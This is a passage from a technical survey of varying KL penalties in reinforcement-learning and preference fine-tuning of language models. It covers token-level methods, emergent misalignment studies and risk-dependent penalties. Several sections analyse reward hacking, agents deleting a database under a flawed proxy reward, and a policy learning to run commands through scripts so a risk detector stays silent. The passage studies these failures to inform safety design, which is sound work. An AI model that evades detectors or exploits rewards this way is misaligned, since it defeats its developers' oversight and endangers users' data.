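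Reasoning tokens have no KL penalty, and clipping begins only when their probability has changed by 50% in an update. Knowledge tokens have a KL penalty with β = 0.001 and a clipping range of 20%. Tokens are ranked separately within each response because a single cutoff for the whole batch can leave a confident response with hardly any reasoning tokens (4.34% in one case).

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

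| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Archer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 46.8 | 53.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3 | 61.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.7 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 53.3 | 68.8 | 74.6 |

On programming benchmarks, Archer beat GRPO by 3.0 points with the 1.5B model and by 1.1 points with the 4B model.

The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so these gains don't show that the penalty needs to vary. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark, GRPO scored 26.0%. Archer scored 26.6% without its KL penalty, 29.4% at β = 0.001 and 26.2% at β = 0.005, so most of its advantage there depended on a small penalty. Liu and colleagues write that a uniform penalty slows learning and lowers final performance, but they don't report scores for that setting.

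Varying the clipping range may have helped too. Archer scored 27.7% with a range of 20% for all tokens, and 29.4% when the range for reasoning tokens was 50%. But widening that range to 60% lowered the score to 26.0%. Such a steep drop after a small change suggests that differences of two or three points may be partly noise.

A β of 0.001 can steady training but does little to limit where the policy ends up. Raising an action's probability from one in a billion to near certainty increases its log-probability by about 21 nats, which adds a penalty of only about 0.02. By comparison, after GRPO's normalization, the advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by at least 2.

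*MGE-PO* (2026) replaces the two groups with a gradual rule. If H̄ is the average token entropy, a token with entropy H has its penalty multiplied by

1 + 0.2 · (1 − H/H̄)

with a minimum of zero. A fully predictable token has a weight of 1.2, and a token with six times the average entropy has none. The paper warns that the average of these weights doesn't determine the strength of the total penalty, because the weights can correlate with the drift. If the policy drifts mostly at uncertain tokens, the total penalty is weaker than under a uniform β with the same average.

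The method in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps the ordinary penalty on tokens that are essential to the reasoning, rather than relaxing it. It removes the penalty only from redundant tokens in responses that exceed a length limit, and adds a term that discourages those tokens. The method is meant to shorten answers without damaging reasoning the model can already do, whereas Archer is meant to teach better reasoning.

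### One token in five thousand

KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves nearly all tokens unpenalized. Its purpose is to prevent entropy collapse, in which the policy becomes almost deterministic and stops trying new solutions. A small update changes the entropy in state s by about

−Cov(log π(v|s), Δz(v))

where Δz(v) is the change in the score that the network gives token v before these scores become probabilities. Entropy falls when an update favours tokens that were already likely. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found that this formula predicted the direction of the change in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints.

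KL-Cov penalizes only the tokens that contribute most to this effect. To find them, it multiplies how far each sampled token's log-probability lies from the batch average by how far its advantage does, then selects the tokens with the highest products. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives their share as 0.02%, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists a penalty weight of 1.0. The penalty is measured against the policy that generated the batch, so it works like a trust region. A related method, Clip-Cov, removes a small set of high-covariance tokens from the update instead of penalizing them, as *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains.

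Later comparisons gave mixed results. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models once with each of six methods and averaged their accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. With the 3B model, KL-Cov averaged 23.4%, slightly below GRPO's 24.4%. With the 7B model, it had the best average, 35.7% against 31.7% for GRPO. But that lead comes from three small sets of competition problems, on which KL-Cov solved nine more problems than GRPO in total. On MATH500, the largest benchmark, KL-Cov scored below GRPO at both sizes.

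Clip-Cov had the best average at 3B, but its 7B run collapsed, with accuracy on MATH500 falling from 60.8% to 0.2% in 400 steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, also warns that Clip-Cov slows collapses but doesn't prevent all of them. In *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026), Clip-Cov's scores on four competition sets ranged from 4.6 points above GRPO's to 1.2 points below.

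Preserving entropy may not be the right target. One of the six methods drove entropy almost to zero early in training, and its 7B model still scored 71.0% on MATH500, close to GRPO's 71.8%.

### A separate β for each preference pair

Because DPO has β inside its loss, a developer can choose a different β for every pair of responses. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, do this with a method called ε-DPO. For each pair, they estimate how the policy would differ if β were slightly smaller or larger. This requires no extra training. If f and f_ref are the scores that the policy and the reference give each token, the two estimates are

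f + ε · (f − f_ref) for β/(1 + ε)

f − ε · (f − f_ref) for β/(1 − ε)

The first moves slightly further from the reference, and the second moves slightly back. If moving away makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one and moving back makes it less likely, the pair gets the smaller β. If the opposite happens, the pair gets the larger β. Otherwise β stays the same.

The test roughly checks whether training has so far moved the policy in the right direction on a pair. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the pair gets a larger β. Lee and colleagues found that such pairs had smaller reward margins on average. In DPO, a larger β also increases the gradient on a pair the policy gets wrong, so the change gives that pair more weight in the update as well as tightening the anchor.

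With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ε-DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, compared with 40.3% for ordinary DPO. β-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts β for a whole batch, had 43.4% according to its own paper.

It isn't clear that varying β between pairs caused this gain. Within a batch, the largest and smallest β differ only by a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), or about 2% if ε is 0.01. But after each step, the batch average becomes the new starting β. If 60% of pairs lower β and 10% raise it, β falls by about 0.5% per step and reaches a tenth of its original value after about 470 steps. The method may therefore work mainly by lowering β over time. A run that applied the same average β to every pair would show whether the variation between pairs matters.

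### A separate β for each token in a pair

Se-DPO, whose theory of token weights appeared earlier, uses a small network to set each token's weight from the reference policy's entropy at that token and the size of the token's implied reward, β · log(π/π_ref). Zhao and colleagues treat high reference entropy as a sign of noise. In their data, it had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much a token's implied reward fluctuated in the second half of training. In theory, Se-DPO therefore tightens the anchor where reference entropy is high, while Archer removes it at uncertain tokens. In practice, the network learns by minimizing the same preference loss as the policy, which doesn't constrain it to follow the theory.

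With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Se-DPO had an uncorrected win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.8% for DPO. When the researchers froze the token weights after a short warm-up, the win rate was only 41.2%, so the gain depended on updating the weights as the policy changed. But on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, the Se-DPO model scored 6.9, compared with 8.2 for DPO and 7.9 before any preference training. An anchor is meant to prevent this kind of loss, but Zhao and colleagues leave the trade-off for future work.

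*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) tightens the anchor on important tokens because they dominate the reward and are therefore the most vulnerable to reward hacking. Se-DPO does the opposite, loosening the anchor on tokens with large implied rewards because they carry the most information about people's preferences.

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ra-DPO, which builds on a version of DPO whose loss includes the KL divergence from the reference to the trained policy at each token. This divergence is an average of log(π_ref/π) over the reference's next-token distribution. Ra-DPO replaces the average with a risk measure, such as conditional value at risk, which averages only over the unfavourable part of a distribution. The loss then responds more to uneven drift, but the rule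 is the same whether or not a request is dangerous, because "risk" here refers to the statistical measure.

It also offers little protection against rare harmful actions, because the average weights each action by its probability under the reference. Even measuring only the worst 1% of the distribution would raise the database deletion's weight from one in a billion to at most one in ten million. On AlpacaEval, the better of two Ra-DPO versions had a length-corrected win rate of 55.7%, compared with 44.7% for DPO, and training with it generally caused less drift. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the models became less harmful.

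### Different domains

Varying β by domain is simpler, because developers usually know which training set a prompt came from. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that in some, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none can give better results. DeepSeek doesn't give values of β or say which domains need a stronger penalty. It trained the model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, so one β would have had to suit all three. The finding fits the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, in which the same β could help with one kind of reward and hurt with another.

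*DeepSeek-V3.2* also corrects a common estimate of the KL divergence that makes even a uniform penalty uneven between tokens. With q = π_ref/π for a sampled token, the usual estimate is

q − log q − 1

The estimate's derivative with respect to the token's log-probability is 1 − q, where q = π_ref/π. If the policy makes a token a thousand times less likely than the reference does, the estimate pulls its probability back up with a strength of 999. If the policy makes it a thousand times more likely, the estimate pulls its probability down with a strength of just under 1. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the text. When π and π_old are nearly equal, the derivative becomes log(π/π_ref), and the pull has a strength of 6.9 in both cases.

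DeepSeek made the correction because the huge upward pulls destabilized training, but the correction also matters for safety. Once the probability of deleting the database has risen from one in a billion to 1%, the usual estimate pulls it down with a strength of 1, while the corrected estimate does so with a strength of 16. Code that uses the usual estimate is therefore weakest against rare actions that have become common.

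### Uncertain tokens and uncertain rewards

The evidence for relaxing the penalty on tokens the reference policy is uncertain about comes from addition, mathematics and programming, where a program computes the reward. If the reference policy gives similar probabilities to two steps in a proof, a reliable reward can show which one works. GARDO, the method for image models that penalizes only suspiciously high scores, instead addresses rewards that may be wrong.

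These methods measure different things. Token entropy is high whenever the model assigns substantial probability to several continuations, even if they are harmless synonyms. Reward error can be large even when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. Whether to loosen or tighten the anchor at an uncertain token therefore depends on the reward. This may explain why Vassoyan and colleagues, whose reward was always right, loosen the anchor where the reference has high entropy, while Zhao and colleagues, who had noisy preference data, tighten it there.

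A dangerous choice can easily fall on a high-entropy token. Suppose an agent finds that a server's disk is full. The reference policy asks the user 55% of the time, compresses old files 40% of the time and deletes the database 5% of the time. This choice has an entropy of about 0.85 nats, which probably places it in the top fifth of the response's tokens by entropy. If the proxy reward for deletion is 1 higher than for the other two actions, the optimal policy under a uniform β of 0.5 deletes the database 28% of the time. Under Archer's rule, β is zero at this token, so the optimal policy always deletes it.

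Archer would leave the agent free to choose deletion, then keep the remaining tokens of the command close to the reference, because they are predictable once that choice is made. Anchoring those tokens wouldn't prevent the deletion, since the reference would also finish the command once it was started.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Llama-2-7B-Chat opens its refusals of plainly harmful requests with low-entropy stock phrases, so an entropy-based rule would protect these phrases much as a constraint on the first tokens does. On a borderline request, however, the model may give substantial probability to both refusing and complying. The entropy-based rule would then let fine-tuning change the first token's distribution, while the position-based constraint would still restrict it.

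Reward hacking can also occur at predictable tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without known answers, where a response earns reward if its final answer matches the majority answer. The paper argues that under a uniform penalty per token, a policy that settles on one answer and leaves its reasoning unchanged incurs only a small total penalty, because the answer is only a few tokens long. By the end of a long derivation, those tokens may have very low entropy.

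Entropy also tends to be higher when the model is failing. For all 12 trained models, Yu and colleagues found higher average entropy in failed responses than in successful responses to the same questions. A penalty that loosens as entropy rises is therefore looser, on average, in failed responses. This helps learning if the reward reflects the failure, but otherwise gives the policy more room to exploit the reward.

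A developer could multiply the two signals, but the entropy factor can overwhelm the other. At a critical token, Vassoyan and colleagues' factor is about a billionth, so even a hundredfold increase for an unreliable reward would leave almost no penalty. Taking the larger of two separate weights would work better, since the anchor would then loosen only where the reference is unsure and the reward is reliable. However, reward models usually score whole responses, so an uncertain score can't be traced to a particular token. The developer would have to tighten the anchor on the entire response and give up most of the freedom that helped these models learn.

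## How a risk-dependent penalty can fail

The formulas for β(s) rest on three assumptions: the policy can stay the same in one context while it changes in another, the developer knows which contexts are risky, and the reference policy behaves well in those contexts. Any of these can be false. A varying penalty can also favor policies that steer toward contexts where the penalty is weak.

### Drift spreads between contexts

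A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes a response more likely on one prompt usually changes its probability on others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in a setting small enough to compute exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers. The reward program accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. In some runs every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others several or all of the problems shared one.

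Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability that the model gave to accepted answers, averaged over problems. All accepted answers earn the same reward, so this share should not change under the formula for the optimum. But it fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, and final accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0%, with large differences between runs, and accuracy was 84.0%. Tripling the learning rate raised the share to about 73%.

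The difference comes from the shared parameters. Training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability on every problem, and training on one that rejects it lowers that probability. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference.

This is a difficulty for a risk signal computed from one prompt at a time. The reward program made exactly one mistake per problem in all of these runs, so such a signal would have set the same β for every run.

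Spreading can also help, and a KL penalty then hinders it. In the runs with separate wrong answers, raising β to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting value and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. At that share, accuracy can't exceed about 0.87, so about two thirds of the drop came from wrong answers that the penalty preserved, and the rest from answers that the program rejected. The model is tiny, the researchers planted the wrong answers, and the direction of the effect sometimes depended on the learning rate, so the numbers are weak evidence about large models. The mechanism should still apply to them.

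When prompts share parameters, the penalty's effect also depends on how often risky prompts occur in training. In the extreme case, a single parameter controls an action's probability on all prompts. For small changes, the policy's drift then depends on β(s) only through its average over the training prompts. If 1% of prompts are risky, raising β from 0.1 to 1 on those prompts raises the average from 0.1 to 0.109, and the policy drifts only about 8% less. If the developer samples risky prompts more often, making them a fifth of each batch, the average is 0.28. A risky context that never occurs in training doesn't affect the average, however large its β.

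### Narrow training with broad effects

The most worrying kind of spread is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then suggested self-harm or expressed racist and sexist views when asked questions that had nothing to do with code.

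Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The KL term penalized the model for diverging from its original version, but only on the training examples. They wanted the model to learn the narrow task and still answer general questions normally. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the four datasets.

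| Penalty weight | General questions | Questions from the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

A weight of 0.1 prevented about 90% of the spread, but also about half of the narrow learning. No weight in the table both prevented the spread and preserved the narrow learning.

The same penalty could also block harmless learning. In one task, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings, such as + for ×. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions of this task, while the penalized model never exceeded 1%. Yet the penalty slightly improved answers to questions in Faroese, from 41.6% to 44.6%. One possible reason is that the original model strongly predicts the usual meaning of + but makes less confident predictions in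 Faroese. With GRPO on school mathematics, a smaller model's accuracy was 90.7% without a penalty and 87.7% at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it was 61.3%, lower than before training.

Mixing a few harmless examples into the training data was a strong alternative to the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which a misaligned model assigned much lower probability than the original model did. With 5% of such data mixed in, misalignment on general questions fell to 1.0%, and performance on the narrow task did not drop. But 13% of the answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 1% under the KL penalty. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty led to less misalignment than the mixed data (2.8% against 4.5%) but again prevented more than half of the narrow learning.

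Those penalties applied to the task itself. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) came closer to a state-dependent penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and applied a KL penalty only on about 300 separate examples of helpful and harmless behaviour, so β(s) was effectively zero on the task and positive on those examples. This worked better than several more sophisticated methods and than training on the 300 examples directly. One of the researchers suggests that direct training taught the model the quirks of that dataset, whereas the penalty only required it to behave as before. Stronger protection still meant less learning.

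The protection was also narrow. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisors. Users in the training data proposed only correct answers, so the model learned to agree with them. It then confirmed false claims about other mathematics, capital cities and medicine. Examples of the assistant correcting users protected mainly against errors on related topics. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers to those problems.

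In a toy experiment from the same study, the model learned a rule for coloring points that applied to seven categories of trigger words. When the researchers reversed the rule for one category, the change spread to all the others, where accuracy fell to zero. Adding training examples for one word from another category helped little beyond that word, but adding examples for five words from that category also improved accuracy in other categories.

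An anchor may also have to stay in place permanently. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* by Soligo and colleagues found that broad misalignment takes a smaller change in the parameters than narrow misalignment and is more stable. A KL penalty could keep the misalignment narrow, but the misalignment spread after a little more training without the penalty. Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to solve this either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run in which the model stayed better aligned and learned the task equally well.

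All of these percentages are rough. Each figure from Kaczér and colleagues' fine-tuning on harmful data comes from a single run. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples, but most of the effect disappeared when the responses were made equal in length.

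Developers can respond to spreading drift by adding risky prompts to every batch and applying only the penalty to them, with no reward. The evidence suggests that these prompts should closely resemble the contexts the developer worries about, and that ordinary prompts should keep some penalty because the drift starts there.

### The risk signal makes mistakes

Suppose 1% of contexts are risky, and a judge or probe flags 95% of the risky ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 contexts, it flags 95 of the 100 risky ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 16% of the flagged contexts are risky, and the five risky contexts it misses stay loosely tied to the reference policy.

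A false alarm slows learning somewhat, but a miss is more serious because it can let the policy delete a database. In the earlier example of a deletion that the proxy wrongly rewards, the optimal policy deletes the database 33% of the time at β = 0.05 and one time in a million at β = 0.145. If the developer uses the larger β wherever the detector raises an alarm and the smaller one elsewhere, the average probability of deletion in risky contexts is 1.6%, about a twentieth of the probability without a detector. But a uniform β of 0.06 would be about as safe without a detector.

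Almost all the remaining deletions happen in contexts the detector missed, so a larger β on flagged contexts wouldn't help. Raising β on unflagged contexts from 0.05 to 0.06 would lower the average to below 0.1%. With an imperfect detector, the lowest value of β(s) can matter more than the highest.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much β(s) should vary. A flagged context is about 300 times as likely to be risky as an unflagged one. If the deletion should be 300 times as rare in flagged contexts, β needs to rise only from 0.06 to about 0.09. A developer who sets β ten times higher after every alarm is treating every flagged context as certain to be risky, when the chance is 16%.

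Lowering the alarm threshold is another option. If the detector then caught 99% of risky contexts but flagged 20% of safe ones, it would miss a fifth as many risky contexts as before and raise four times as many false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the larger β only slows learning, but not if it prevents the model from learning a useful task.

The number of risky contexts a detector misses is hard to measure. In the example, only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged contexts are risky, so a reviewer would have to read about 1,900 of them to find one. A test set in which half the contexts are risky would give a good estimate of the detector's recall, but only if its risky contexts resemble those in training.

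The judge's errors are probably also systematic. Kaczér and colleagues warn that language-model judges may misjudge particular dialects, cultures and writing styles, and may treat a cautious tone as a sign of safety. False alarms could then fall mostly on one group of users. A judge that misses one kind of dangerous context will tend to miss it throughout training, so the policy has many chances to learn the wrong behaviour there. A policy trained against a detector may also learn to avoid triggering it.

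### Loosely tied states become attractive

In the example where the reference gives 1% probability to the only rewarded action, the soft value V(s), which counts both reward and penalty, is 0.18 in a state with β = 0.2 and 0.02 in a state with β = 1. The two states have the same actions and rewards and differ only in the penalty, so an agent that can choose between them does better in the state with the lower β.

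For instance, an agent might be able to run a command directly, which triggers the detector, or put it in a script, which doesn't. Suppose the reference policy chooses each route half the time, and β is 0.2 when the agent makes the choice. The optimal policy then uses the script, the loosely tied route, 69% of the time, although it is no safer and no more useful.

Whether training creates this incentive directly depends on where the penalty enters the code. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, split the gradient of the average penalty into two parts:

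E[Σ_t ∇k_t] + E[Σ_t k_t · ∇log π(y|x)]

Here k_t is the estimated KL divergence at token t, and π(y|x) is the probability of the whole response. The first part adjusts the policy's probabilities at the tokens it has already reached. The second part makes responses with large penalties less likely, along with the early choices that led to them. If a developer subtracts the penalty from the reward, training uses the second part. GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss at each token, so its training uses only the first part.

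Suppose that, partway through training, the policy takes the rewarded action 60% of the time in both states, with a KL divergence of 2.09 nats in each. If the penalty is part of the reward, the loosely tied route is worth 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18, and the tightly tied route is worth 0.60 − 2.09 = −1.49. Training therefore pushes the earlier choice toward the loosely tied route. With a per-token penalty, both routes are worth 0.60, so training does not push the earlier choice that way.

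However, a per-token penalty removes only the direct incentive to take the loose route. It still pulls the policy back toward the reference in the tightly tied state, until the policy takes the rewarded action there only 2.7% of the time. The loose route then earns an average reward of 0.60 and the tight one 0.03. Since the earlier choice now depends on reward alone, the policy shifts toward the loose route. The shift happens later than when the penalty was part of the reward, but the policy ends up taking the loose route more often, 95% of the time.

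There are other reasons to prefer one placement or the other. Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics. The models performed best, on mathematics and on other subjects, when they subtracted the simple log-ratio from the reward. This subtraction gives the correct gradient for the whole response. Zhang and Ba prefer a per-token penalty when the reasoning is long and the rewards are reliable.

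A risk-dependent penalty fails if the developer adds the simple log-ratio to the loss. The gradient of that term averages to zero, so it adds noise without anchoring the policy, and Shah and colleagues found that this could make training unstable. A larger β(s) in risky contexts would then add the most noise where the developer most wanted stability.

The incentive isn't always harmful. If the risk signal is accurate, a policy that prefers states where the penalty is weak also prefers safe states, and an agent might learn to test a command on a copy before running it on the live server. But the agent might also avoid necessary risky work, much as one of the cautious methods in Laroche and colleagues' grid experiment never went to the goal.

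The simplest remedy is to base β on things the policy can't influence, such as the user's prompt or the permissions the developer has given the agent, and to keep it fixed for the whole task. Every route then has the same β, so the policy can't gain by switching. But such a rule can't respond to a danger that appears partway through the task. A compromise is to let β rise during a task but never fall. The agent then can't escape a strong penalty once it has triggered one, although it can still try to avoid triggering it.

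### The reference itself behaves badly

In the multiplication experiment, the KL penalty preserved wrong answers because the reference policy already gave them. Kaczér and colleagues explicitly assume that their reference model is aligned. Azarbal and colleagues had good reason to trust theirs, since none of the original Qwen3-8B's answers scored below 80 out of 100 for alignment. A developer can't assume that the reference is aligned in the riskiest contexts, which may be rare in its training data.

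In the earlier example, an agent finds a server's disk full, and the reference policy deletes the database 5% of the time. If the proxy reward for deletion is 1 higher than for the other actions, the optimal policy deletes it 12.5% of the time at β = 1. A larger β brings this closer to 5%, but never below it. The developer can get below 5% by using a different reference in such contexts. If the new reference deletes the database only 0.01% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 deletes it 0.03% of the time.

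A developer could get a safer reference by running the original model with an added instruction to be cautious and using its probabilities as the reference in risky contexts. Another option is a checkpoint with more thorough safety training, such as the version of Llama 2 that Qi and colleagues trained to recover from a harmful opening. Choosing a reference by context is practical for large models, since the developers of GLM-5 and Motif 3 already choose a teacher for each prompt in their distillation stages.

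A safer reference pulls the policy toward more cautious behaviour. In the server example, the model starts at a KL divergence of 0.26 nats from its new reference, so the penalty begins to change its behaviour before any reward does. This is useful if the context is risky, but 84% of the contexts flagged by the detector described above are safe. A false alarm only prevents the policy from improving when the reference is the original model, but a more cautious reference teaches the policy to be cautious where it shouldn't be, and the shared parameters can spread this caution to contexts that the detector never flagged.

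Kaczér and colleagues had a related problem when selecting harmless examples to mix into their training data. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and training on them made answers to general questions less coherent. Removing the refusals lowered the share of incoherent answers from 17% to 13%, and misalignment fell slightly too.

A developer who is unsure whether a context is risky can penalize the distance from both references. This has the same effect as penalizing the distance from a weighted geometric mean of the two, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. If the safer reference gets 16% of the weight, to match the 16% chance that a flagged context is risky, the combined reference deletes the database 1.9% of the time. That is lower than the other reference's 5% but much higher than the safer reference's 0.01%, so the benefit of a safer reference depends on how accurately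 the risk signal identifies risky contexts.

A more limited change avoids much of this dependence. The developer can keep the original reference but lower its probability for a list of destructive commands and rescale the other probabilities. A false alarm then does little harm, because the agent seldom needs those commands in a safe context and the reference hardly changes for everything else. But this covers only the commands that someone thought to list, so an agent could still destroy the same data with a command that looks routine.
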